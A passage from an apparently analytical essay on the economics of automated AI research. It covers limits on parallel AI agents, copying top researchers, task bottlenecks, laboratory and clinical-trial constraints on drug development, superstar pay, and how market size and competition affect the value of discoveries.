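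Other experiments suggest that organisation matters more than numbers. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared several ways of using a group of AI researchers to speed up low-level code. Code from researchers that shared their experience and had specialised roles took 1.9 to 27.5% less time to run than code from researchers that explored independently. Sharing without specialised roles was 1.3 to 33.9% worse than sharing with them. *AIM* (2026) describes software that tracks research ideas and decides how much of the budget each gets. The software beat the strongest existing method by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on another. These are early examples of parallelisation technology, and so far they have only modestly raised the limit on what many copies can achieve together.

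Adding agents works well when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), every agent controlled a separate robot, tested its own hypothesis and copied successful methods from the others. Groups with more agents and robots found a reliable method much sooner. Since the number of robots increased with the number of agents, the experiment provides little evidence about what extra agents could do with the same number of robots.

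Trammell proposes measuring how many AI agents can usefully work together by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for a fixed period. The limit with the available methods would be the group size beyond which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise. The period has to stay the same because a longer project also slows down as its easy ideas run out.

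### Copying one brilliant researcher

Unlike new human colleagues, new AI copies can start with everything the existing ones know, according to Trammell, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. A thousand copies could begin work at once, without having to be taught how a company's systems work. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

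AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start a rival company. In some economic models, this would greatly speed up technological progress, because companies lose less of what they invest in research. But people who change employers take ideas with them, so the field as a whole could suffer if nobody moved.

Trammell accepts that today's AI copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. But a company can retrain a neural network far more easily than it can change a person's mind, so copies that kept learning from different work could eventually differ more than people do. Companies can also erase a copy's memory of failed attempts, which seems to help and isn't possible with human colleagues.

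People who write about automated research disagree about how far copying could replace hiring. Suppose a company can make 1,000 copies of one outstanding researcher or hire 1,000 more people. The case for copying is that talent is scarce. The company would hire the best candidates first, so later recruits would tend to be weaker, but every copy would be as good as the first. The copies could also work on different problems and study different subjects, as human researchers do when they change fields.

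Sceptics agree that a few copies would be nearly as useful as a few new colleagues, but doubt that this would hold for a whole company, because everyone would have the same blind spots and nobody would have a different background that might help them notice a mistake. Five copies might not produce five times as many research ideas, let alone ideas five times as good.

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the outstanding researcher would eventually recognise 400 of the 1,000 ideas, and each ordinary researcher would recognise a different random 100. Any number of copies of the outstanding researcher would still recognise only the same 400, while five ordinary researchers would together recognise about 410 and ten about 650. But if the company already has a long list of promising ideas and needs people to test them, variety matters much less, and a thousand copies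 of its best researcher could be ideal. Human scientists who lost a coauthor seem to have missed that person's ideas more than their labour, so copies may be weakest at the most valuable thing a close colleague provides.

### The work that still needs a person

Identical copies of a top researcher would at least have all of that researcher's skills, but present AI systems lack some of those skills. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is also implausible that enough copies of a weak AI system could do so.

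Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, so greater efficiency amounts to having more copies. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the rest. Because the tasks are complements, unlimited copies can raise research capacity to at most

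L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI. The table shows what his formulas then give, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
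|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.9 | 363 | 92,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If people still have to do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from a thousand to a million times human labour achieves almost nothing. Teaching AI to do 90% of the tasks would help far more. But if there is only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share from 90% to 99% brings no gain, because the company has too few copies to spread over the additional tasks.

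For now, people remain necessary: at OpenAI they still choose the research priorities and often have to help agents with longer tasks.

Tadepalli asks whether progress in efficiency and capability is fast enough for a software intelligence explosion. He estimates how many times efficiency gains double AI labour, and how many times capability gains double the ceiling that human-only tasks impose, when the total amount of research ever done doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both numbers were above 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

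Efficiency was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of cases, although extra copies were often useless in the table. These results are compatible because the table holds the share of automated tasks fixed, while Tadepalli expects that share to rise quickly. If it does, the shortage of human labour eases, and progress depends more on how many copies the chips can run.

The high figure for capability depends on how Tadepalli measures automation. METR has estimated the task length, in human working time, at which AI fails half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to this length and none beyond it. On his central estimate, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. That is reasonable if AI struggles with the remaining work because of its length. But people may keep some tasks for other reasons. Deciding which result to trust or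 what to study next can take only an afternoon, and an AI system that can work alone for a month would not necessarily be good at it.

The model also leaves out experiment compute and keeps λ the same no matter how many copies are working. Adding a shortage of chips for experiments, or Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, could lower the 49% but not raise it.

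## Data, laboratory work and clinical trials

Fields differ greatly in how much evidence researchers must gather from the outside world to establish a result, and extra thinking helps most in the fields that need the least. A mathematician can often finish a piece of research without leaving the office, but a chemist has to make the compound, and a doctor testing a drug has to give it to patients and wait.

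### From proofs to patients

METR counted the Jacobian conjecture among the well-known mathematical problems that AI helped to solve in 2026. The conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, a second function of the same kind can undo the first. A single function is enough to refute this if it passes the determinant test but turns two different lists into the same list, because no second function can turn that list back into both.

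A computer can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with ordinary algebra, without laboratory materials or measurements. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Some theoretical physics also needs little data or laboratory work. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website by a physicist turned science writer, describes a challenge to AI companies that Claude met about a month later. The task was to calculate a nine-loop amplitude in a theory called N=4 super-Yang–Mills. Physicists use amplitudes to work out how likely particles are to scatter in a given way, and each extra loop makes the result more precise and the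 calculation much harder. Von Hippel wanted the difficulty to come from the amount of computation, because nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find.

The theory is a simplified version of those that describe real particles, so the answer did not have to match any measurement. Physicists still need an accelerator to find out which theory describes nature.

Computer science comes next because its experiments, including those in machine learning, run on chips. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that researchers in computational fields can go from hypothesis to test and back entirely on a computer. They can still run short of compute or good data.

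In chemistry, someone has to make a substance and then identify it. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran for 17 days, and its team reported that it had made about two thirds of its target compounds. Other chemists re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. Making the samples had been easier to automate than identifying them reliably.

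Biology research also has to wait for living things to grow. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents searching DNA data had found a group of enzymes whose layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which also mentions a biologist in Copenhagen who says his group had already worked on these enzymes for four years. A thousand agents can search a thousand pieces of DNA at once, but nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory experiments. Anthropic built its own laboratory for this kind of work, and people do all the bench work there.

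OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes immunologists who had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. GPT-5 identified the likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment that confirmed it. But it worked from an unpublished chart of the team's results, and somebody then had to run the experiment. OpenAI chose the case because it went well, so it is weak evidence of how often such suggestions are right.

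*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why mathematics has moved faster than biomedicine. When checking an answer is very easy, an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and may only partly answer the question. Medicine is the extreme case because the final test must be done in people.

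### Satellite images and cell lines

Two studies of human scientists measured what happens when data or materials become easier to get.

Landsat, a series of American satellites, has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, but for years its images were expensive and came with restrictions on sharing. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied what researchers did as prices fell and the restrictions loosened. They matched about 24,000 papers by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 places. Better access led to more and better papers based on Landsat. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most, and newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes.

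Some of these papers may have replaced work the same people would have done with other data, so science as a whole may have gained less than Landsat research did. Even so, the new users evidently had the ability to do this work before they could afford the images.

In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied biological resource centres, which store cell lines, microbes and other samples, check that they are correctly labelled, and send them to any qualified laboratory that asks. Papers whose materials end up in such a centre get more citations, but this may just be because scientists deposit their most important materials.

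To get around this, Furman and Stern used cases in which whole collections moved to a large American centre for reasons that had little to do with any one sample, such as the previous host losing its funding. The papers linked to these samples were often years old when the collections moved, but their citations then rose by at least half compared with similar papers. The knowledge in the papers had not changed, but other laboratories could now get the materials and trust them.

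These findings have opposite implications for automated researchers. A million copies of an AI researcher can use a satellite image as easily as one can, so opening an existing archive could be worth far more with abundant AI labour than it was to human scientists. But a vial of cells can serve only one experiment at a time, and a centre has to grow more for every laboratory that asks. New measurements are scarcer still, because somebody has to make them.

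### Why a backlog grows

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

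One would expect this if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Suppose a laboratory has 20 hypotheses worth testing each year and can test all of them. AI then raises the number of hypotheses to 30 and tests to 22, so the backlog grows by eight a year. The laboratory has 50% more hypotheses but only 10% more results, and further hypotheses would only lengthen the backlog.

A longer queue of hypotheses has some value if scientists can tell which ones are good. If the value of hypotheses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the laboratory could rank them perfectly, testing the best 22 of 30 would raise the average value from 0.50 to 0.63. If the laboratory could not rank them at all, the average would stay at 0.50. Better research judgement is therefore worth most where tests are scarce. With perfect judgement and an endless list, the average in this example could still only double. It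 could rise much further in a field where a few hypotheses are worth thousands of ordinary ones.

Other results from the survey point to the same bottleneck. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main constraint had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Gamble reports that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of all respondents, and closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

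Checking the AI's output also uses some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. A mathematician can sometimes check a result by reading a proof, but a biologist may have to go to the laboratory. Gamble notes that in physical fields, checking the AI's output means running the experiment.

All of this is self-reported, like the staff surveys at Anthropic. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses. A backlog could grow just because AI makes it easy to write down ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, although Codreanu told Gamble he suspects most are worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI nudged their own work towards safer projects, which would make the extra ideas less valuable.

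Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that avoids some of these problems. Economists gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group over six months. The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects and were more likely to use AI to analyse data (42% against 35%), but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short to see a difference in papers, since social science projects often take years. The result is equally compatible with a bottleneck later in the process, and only a longer follow-up could distinguish the two explanations.

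The same study found that people who chose to adopt coding agents produced more research than people who did not. That comparison alone would have suggested a large effect, but ambitious researchers probably adopt new tools sooner, much as successful mathematicians are more likely to move to the United States.

### What a dollar buys when some tasks stay slow

Benjamin Jones's model of research as a list of tasks turns this into a calculation. Each task, labelled j, contributes an amount of work r(j), and a laboratory divides its budget to get the fastest progress it can:

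progress = constant × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ).

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks, and θ (theta) has the same role as ρ in the constant-elasticity formula. At θ = −1 the result is a harmonic average, in which the slowest tasks count most.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks and do nothing for the rest. If the rest now take a share s of the budget, the model gives a simple limit at θ = −1:

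greatest gain in progress per dollar = 1/s².

The share is squared because the laboratory also puts the money it saves into the remaining tasks. Progress per dollar can rise 100-fold if those tasks take a tenth of the budget, fourfold if they take half, and only about 1.6-fold if they take four fifths.

The 2.25-fold limit from the first section assumed that machines became perfect at everything except human labour, which makes up two thirds of the budget. Much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which would still cost money however intelligent AI became. Jones therefore also considers AI that perfects only half of that third. Five sixths of the budget then remains, and progress per dollar rises by a factor of only 1.44.

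There is some evidence for θ = −1. Jones cites work in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they measured how differences between people on a team affected its output, and machines may combine with people differently.

As an informal test, Jones also notes that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, while a person working by hand would need a lifetime. Economists invert such matrices constantly, yet nobody thinks economics has progressed millions of times faster since they got computers.

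For a tenfold acceleration at θ = −1, machines would have to take over at least about half of what human researchers now do. With only half taken over, they would need to be almost infinitely productive. With 60% taken over, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and with 80%, about ten times. In a field full of laboratory work, a competent robot technician could therefore be more useful than another genius.

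The formula may still overestimate how much faster medicine would progress, because it assumes that money can speed up the remaining work. More money pays for more trials, and often for bigger ones, but measuring whether patients survive for five years still takes five years.

Jones later helped lead Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which combined an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. In the model, present AI roughly doubles research output in computational fields. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, output rises to 2.02 times its previous level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science, and AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new study, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. If working hours were the only constraint, removing 38% of them from each study would let the same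 people do 1.6 times as many studies.

*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that automating every non-physical step would raise output in those two fields by up to 15 or 16 times. It describes these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and adds that scientists hardly use Claude for the tasks AI is worst at, which include most physical ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

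### One drug, from idea to approval

Drug development shows how much work can remain after the thinking is done. A company picks a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and looks for a molecule that acts on it. It tests the best molecule, called the candidate, for safety in cells and animals, and then runs trials in people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

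*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), from the American trade group BIO and two data companies, gives average times and success rates for the stages of testing in people. The table uses industry averages from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) for the earlier stages and for costs. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

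| Stage | Average time | Chance of passing | Projects starting the stage per approved drug | Cost per approved drug, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 4.5 years | 51% | 36 | $325 million |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | 18 | $92 million |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 13 | $191 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 6.6 | $264 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 1.9 | $287 million |
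| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | 1.1 | $44 million |
| Total | 16 years | 3% | | $1.2 billion |

These cost figures are more than fifteen years old, so the shares are more useful than the totals. The figures also leave out the cost of tying up money for so long. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) included this cost and put the total at $2.6 billion per approved drug, of which about $1.4 billion was actual spending. Other estimates are much lower, partly because they cover different companies and drugs.

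If automated researchers could find a drug candidate instantly and at no cost, the total time would fall from 16 years to 11.5, a reduction of 28%. If they could also replace the tests in cells and animals, it would fall to 10.5 years. Free discovery alone would cut the cost per approved drug by 27%, so the same budget would produce about 1.4 times as many drugs.

That is a useful improvement, but it is tiny compared with a million-fold increase in the number of researchers. A company could also use its automated researchers to produce thousands of candidates instead of a dozen. If these were no better than today's, about 92% of those that entered phase 1 would still fail at some point. The company would need staff, hospitals and willing patients to find out which ones, so a backlog of untested candidates would build up.

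### Better candidates

Failure costs more than discovery, so automated researchers might do more good by improving drug candidates than by finding them quickly. Phase 2 is the obvious target, because fewer than a third of drugs pass it. If twice as many passed, each approved drug would require half as many phase 2 trials and half as much earlier work. The cost per approved drug would fall by 36%, which is more than would be saved if discovery cost nothing. Each successful drug would still take as long to develop.

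Early results suggest that AI helps. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed phase 1, and about 40% had passed phase 2. At success rates of 85% and 40%, a company would need 5.6 candidates entering phase 1 for each approval instead of 13. However, only about ten of the molecules had completed phase 2, so the true phase 2 success rate could easily be no better than the industry's usual rate. Passing phase 1 mostly means that a drug is safe enough to continue.

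A drug can act on its target as intended and still fail in phase 2 because the target matters less to the disease than the drug's designers thought. Designing a better molecule does not solve that. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude matched or outperformed leading experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. The company calls this an early part of drug development and says that many aspects of speeding up that process depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on better science.

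Choosing better drug targets requires information about people. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. Genetically supported targets may also be easier in other ways, so the genetic evidence may not explain the whole difference. Automated researchers could search for such links very quickly if somebody has collected DNA and medical records from enough people. The Landsat result applies here too, though these data are much more sensitive.

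The drug rentosertib shows what fast discovery achieves at present. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, announced it in early 2021 as a candidate for treating a fatal lung disease. The company said it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to the candidate. That is perhaps three years less than the average in the table. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose did better than those on the placebo, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug extends life.

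### Simulating the experiment

A reliable simulation would avoid the wait. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did this for one step. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold often gets close in minutes.

AlphaFold could predict protein structures because scientists had already determined the structures of other proteins by experiment. DeepMind trained it on a public archive of about 170,000 structures, to which laboratories around the world had contributed since 1971. Few other questions in biology have an archive like that. None exists, for example, for how a new drug affects the liver of a 70-year-old who already takes five other medicines. Hall notes that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models to simulate them, and that data to train those models are hard to find.

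Speeding up one step may also do little to speed up a long process. Jones cites AlphaFold as a radical gain on an important task that has not, by itself, made drug design much faster. Simulation probably helps most by removing bad candidates before anyone tests them. If it removed half of the drugs that would fail in phase 2 and none that would pass, the share passing would rise from 29% to 45%. But the simulation's developers would need the results of many past failures to learn which drugs it could safely remove, and companies often keep those results secret.

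### Robots at the bench

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the slow tasks. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots, and described the results in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. They wanted to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

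Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a fluorescent protein at 40% lower cost than the previous record. People still had to prepare and load materials, and the result applies only to that protein, which is unusually easy to measure.

Once GPT-5 had access to the relevant papers, setting the new record took three rounds and about two months, or about three weeks a round. A model that thought a thousand times faster would have saved very little of this time, because most of it presumably went on preparing materials, running the reactions and measuring the results. The gain came from using automation to test about 6,000 mixtures per round, which few human teams could have done by hand, but the number of rounds still determined how long the experiment took.

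Money can buy more such laboratories, which would allow more projects at once, but factories that make laboratory robots cannot expand as quickly as software can be copied. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that today's laboratories can automate mainly some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. He added that these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

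### Shorter trials

Trials and the regulator's review take 10.5 of the 16 years in the table. Halving the length of the three trial phases would save 4.6 years, slightly more than making discovery instant would. Doing both would cut the total to 6.9 years.

Companies spend much of a trial's time waiting for funding and ethics committee approval, finding hospitals, recruiting patients and cleaning data, rather than waiting for biological results. Automated researchers could do a lot of this paperwork and, if hospitals let them read medical records, match patients to trials.

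The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much organisation alone can speed up vaccine development. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Instant design would have saved at most two days of the roughly eleven months that passed before American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use.

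The remaining work took far less time than usual because the company overlapped stages that are normally done one after another, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Infection was also so common that a trial of 30,000 people recorded enough cases within months. Researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and this type of vaccine, so eleven months understates the total work.

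Few diseases produce trial results quickly. If 2% of patients have a heart attack each year, a trial that needs to observe 1,000 heart attacks requires 50,000 patient-years, which could mean 10,000 people for five years or 50,000 for one. A richer sponsor can choose the larger trial. But if the drug takes three years to affect the arteries, the one-year trial will find no effect, however many people join.

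Researchers can also finish a trial sooner by measuring something that changes before the patient's health does, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour. This works only if the early change predicts the later one. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die as those who took the placebo.

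## Customers, competition and the price of a discovery

A drug that passes every trial still earns nothing until somebody buys it. Its revenue then depends on how many people have the disease and how much they, their insurers or their governments will pay. Most useful ideas, including ideas for better AI, also earn only what customers will pay for them.

Suppose a researcher finds an improvement worth 1% of a company's sales. It brings in $500 million a year at a company with annual sales of $50 billion, and $50,000 a year at one with sales of $5 million. With that money, the large company could employ more than 1,400 junior researchers at $350,000 a year each, while the small one could employ one for less than two months. The research is equally good in both cases, so neither the earnings from an idea nor the researcher's salary is a good measure of the researcher's ability.

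### Why a few researchers earn so much

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a postdoctoral AI researcher earns around $50,000 a year and that the most sought-after researchers earn over $30 million, about 600 times as much. The higher figure is a rough guess based on news reports. Most of these top researchers' colleagues at leading AI companies earn less than a tenth as much as they do.

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay. He called this the superstar effect, and it has two conditions:

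* One person's work can reach a very large market.
* A larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor replacement for the best.

Popular musicians meet both conditions. A recording can reach everyone at once, and a fan of Taylor Swift won't be satisfied with twice as many songs by somebody else. Epoch AI estimates that Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely famous singers earned $5–25 million. Truck drivers can't serve a million customers at once, and their pay varies much less. In American data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

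Machine-learning researchers resemble the singers in two ways. An improvement to ChatGPT can reach almost a billion users. And a company that can run only a few large experiments can't replace a researcher who has excellent judgement with several who would choose worse experiments.

A small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in pay. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual sales is hiring someone to direct its largest training run. A very good candidate would increase sales by 1%, and the best candidate by 1.1%. The best candidate is only 10% better but would bring in another $50 million a year. Many people are as good as the first candidate, so the company could hire one of them for $500,000. If a rival of similar size also wanted the best candidate, the two companies might bid that person's pay up to about $50 million, a hundred times as much. To a company with $5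 million in sales, the best candidate would be worth only $5,000 a year more than the first.

A hundredfold gap in pay therefore neither proves nor disproves a hundredfold gap in ability. Epoch AI notes that research may need several skills whose effects multiply, in which case someone twice as good at each of five skills would produce 32 times as much.

Economists disagree about whether stars have to be better than their rivals. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts Rosen's view with his own theory of success in the arts, in which people prefer artists whom others already know and talk about. A star could then be no more talented than many unknown artists. Something similar could happen in AI if investors prefer companies that employ researchers they have heard of.

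### What a copy of a star would be worth

If star researchers were a hundred times as productive as ordinary ones, a company that replaced its staff with the same number of copies of a star could get a hundred times as much research, ignoring limits on compute and cooperation. In the training-run example, it would get about 10% more research.

A single copy could still be very valuable. A company with $50 billion in sales and a very good research director would gain $50 million a year from a copy of the best director. But the company has only one largest training run to direct, so a second copy in the same job would add almost nothing. And once every company could have a copy, none would have to outbid the others for it.

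Epoch AI doubts that forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend much on this pay gap, and the estimates of substitution and research returns in earlier sections don't use it. Tests such as TasteVal are better evidence of ability.

High pay also has other causes, and copying would affect each differently. Top researchers know their employers' trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. A rival might pay millions for that knowledge, but a second copy of the researcher would know nothing the first did not. The secrets would also lose their value as other companies repeated the experiments.

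Many top researchers also manage teams. Part of their pay reflects the work they get from their teams, which a copy without a team could not supply. The copy might, however, be good at directing other automated researchers. Epoch AI expects pay to rise for people with good intuition and management experience as research turns into supervising many AI systems.

Finally, AI companies may pay researchers so much because they think they are in a race. Epoch AI suggests that automating much of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If a researcher raised a company's chance of winning $10 trillion by one in 100,000, that would be worth $100 million, the size of the pay packages Meta reportedly offered OpenAI's researchers. But if the researcher only helps one company win instead of another, the rest of the world may gain very little. Epoch AI compares this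 to traders who spend huge sums to complete a trade slightly sooner.

### Larger markets attract research

Companies also decide what to research partly by how much they expect to sell. This is hard to demonstrate, because a correlation between sales and innovation could mean only that good new products create their own markets.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn got around this problem by using the ageing of the American population. Young adults buy most contraceptives, for example, while people in their fifties buy the most oestrogen and related hormones. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, demand moved from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress.

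Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much people of each age spent on each. They kept those spending patterns fixed and calculated how shifts in the population's age and income alone would have changed each market between 1970 and 2000. Then they compared these potential markets with the drugs American regulators had approved.

For each 1% increase in a drug category's potential market, companies introduced about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so drug approvals grew roughly in proportion to sales, which makes the large effect more plausible. Companies seem to have anticipated the demand, starting research 10 to 20 years before it arrived.

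*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response to market size. In its preferred estimate, a 1% larger expected market led to 0.23% more innovation. At that rate, a market ten times as large would attract 1.7 times as many new drugs. Each additional drug would require an average of $2.5 billion in additional revenue, which has to pay for making and distributing the drug as well as inventing it.

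Automated researchers could lower this requirement. In the previous section's calculation, making discovery free cut the cost of an approved drug by 27%. If the revenue needed fell by the same proportion, it would be about $1.8 billion, and companies could afford to develop drugs for somewhat smaller markets. They would still have little reason to work on a disease whose patients could pay only $200 million in total. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because patients can't pay much.

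Governments can change this by enlarging the market. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study by Amy Finkelstein of three American policies that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate every infant against hepatitis B. Companies responded by starting more trials of new vaccines against the diseases the policies targeted.

Demand affects what kind of improvements companies make as well as how much research they do. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, its cost barely changed but its efficiency improved greatly. The economists Newell, Jaffe and Stavins attribute that efficiency gain to higher energy prices. A company with a million automated researchers would also have reason to choose problems its customers will pay it to solve.

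### Larger markets also attract competitors

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, studied individual French manufacturers instead of whole categories of product. They recorded which products each firm exported to which countries in an early year. If a firm had sold pumps to Brazil, they then measured how Brazil's imports of pumps from everywhere except France changed in later years. The French firm's own inventions could not have caused these changes in demand.

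When export demand grew, firms sold more and hired more people almost immediately, but they filed more patents only two to five years later. A 1% increase in export demand led to about 62 additional patents among roughly 3,100 firms, an increase of 0.8%. Another statistical method gave a much less precise estimate of 171 additional patents. The delay makes it more likely that the firms were doing new research and not just patenting ideas they already had.

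Nearly all the extra patents came from firms whose productivity had been above the median for their industry. Less productive firms also sold more when demand grew, but their patents did not clearly increase. Aghion and colleagues suggest this is because larger markets attract more competitors, and they found that more firms started selling in the countries where demand had grown. In their model, the newcomers take customers mainly from less productive firms, which then have less reason to invest in research. Their data fit this explanation, but the study was not designed to test it against others.

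If a lack of good researchers were holding back the less productive firms, renting automated ones could help them catch up. It would help less if their problem was old machinery or a weak sales network. The strongest firms could also rent automated researchers, and would apply each improvement to more sales.

### When every company can rent the same researcher

How much a company can charge for an improvement depends on what its competitors offer. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the maker of the best drug can charge more than the next-best maker only to the extent that its drug is better.

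Suppose two companies make similar products at a cost of $50 billion a year each. If one improves its product by 20% and the other makes no improvement, the leader can charge about 20% above cost and earn $10 billion a year. But if the other company improves its product by 19%, the leader can charge only about 0.8% above cost and earns around $420 million. The leader's product improved just as much in the second case, but its customers get nearly all of the benefit.

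That outcome is likely if every company can rent equally good automated researchers. Copies of one AI system also tend to have the same ideas, so a rival could make the same discovery independently.

Competitors also limit how long a lead lasts. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, when the market is stable, the value of being the leader is

V = π / (r + n),

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and n is the average number of times a year that somebody overtakes the leader. With an interest rate of 5%, a lead that earns $100 million a year is worth $667 million if rivals overtake the leader once every ten years on average. It is worth $95 million if they do so once a year, and $25 million if they do so every three months. Faster research therefore makes each discovery less valuable to its owner.

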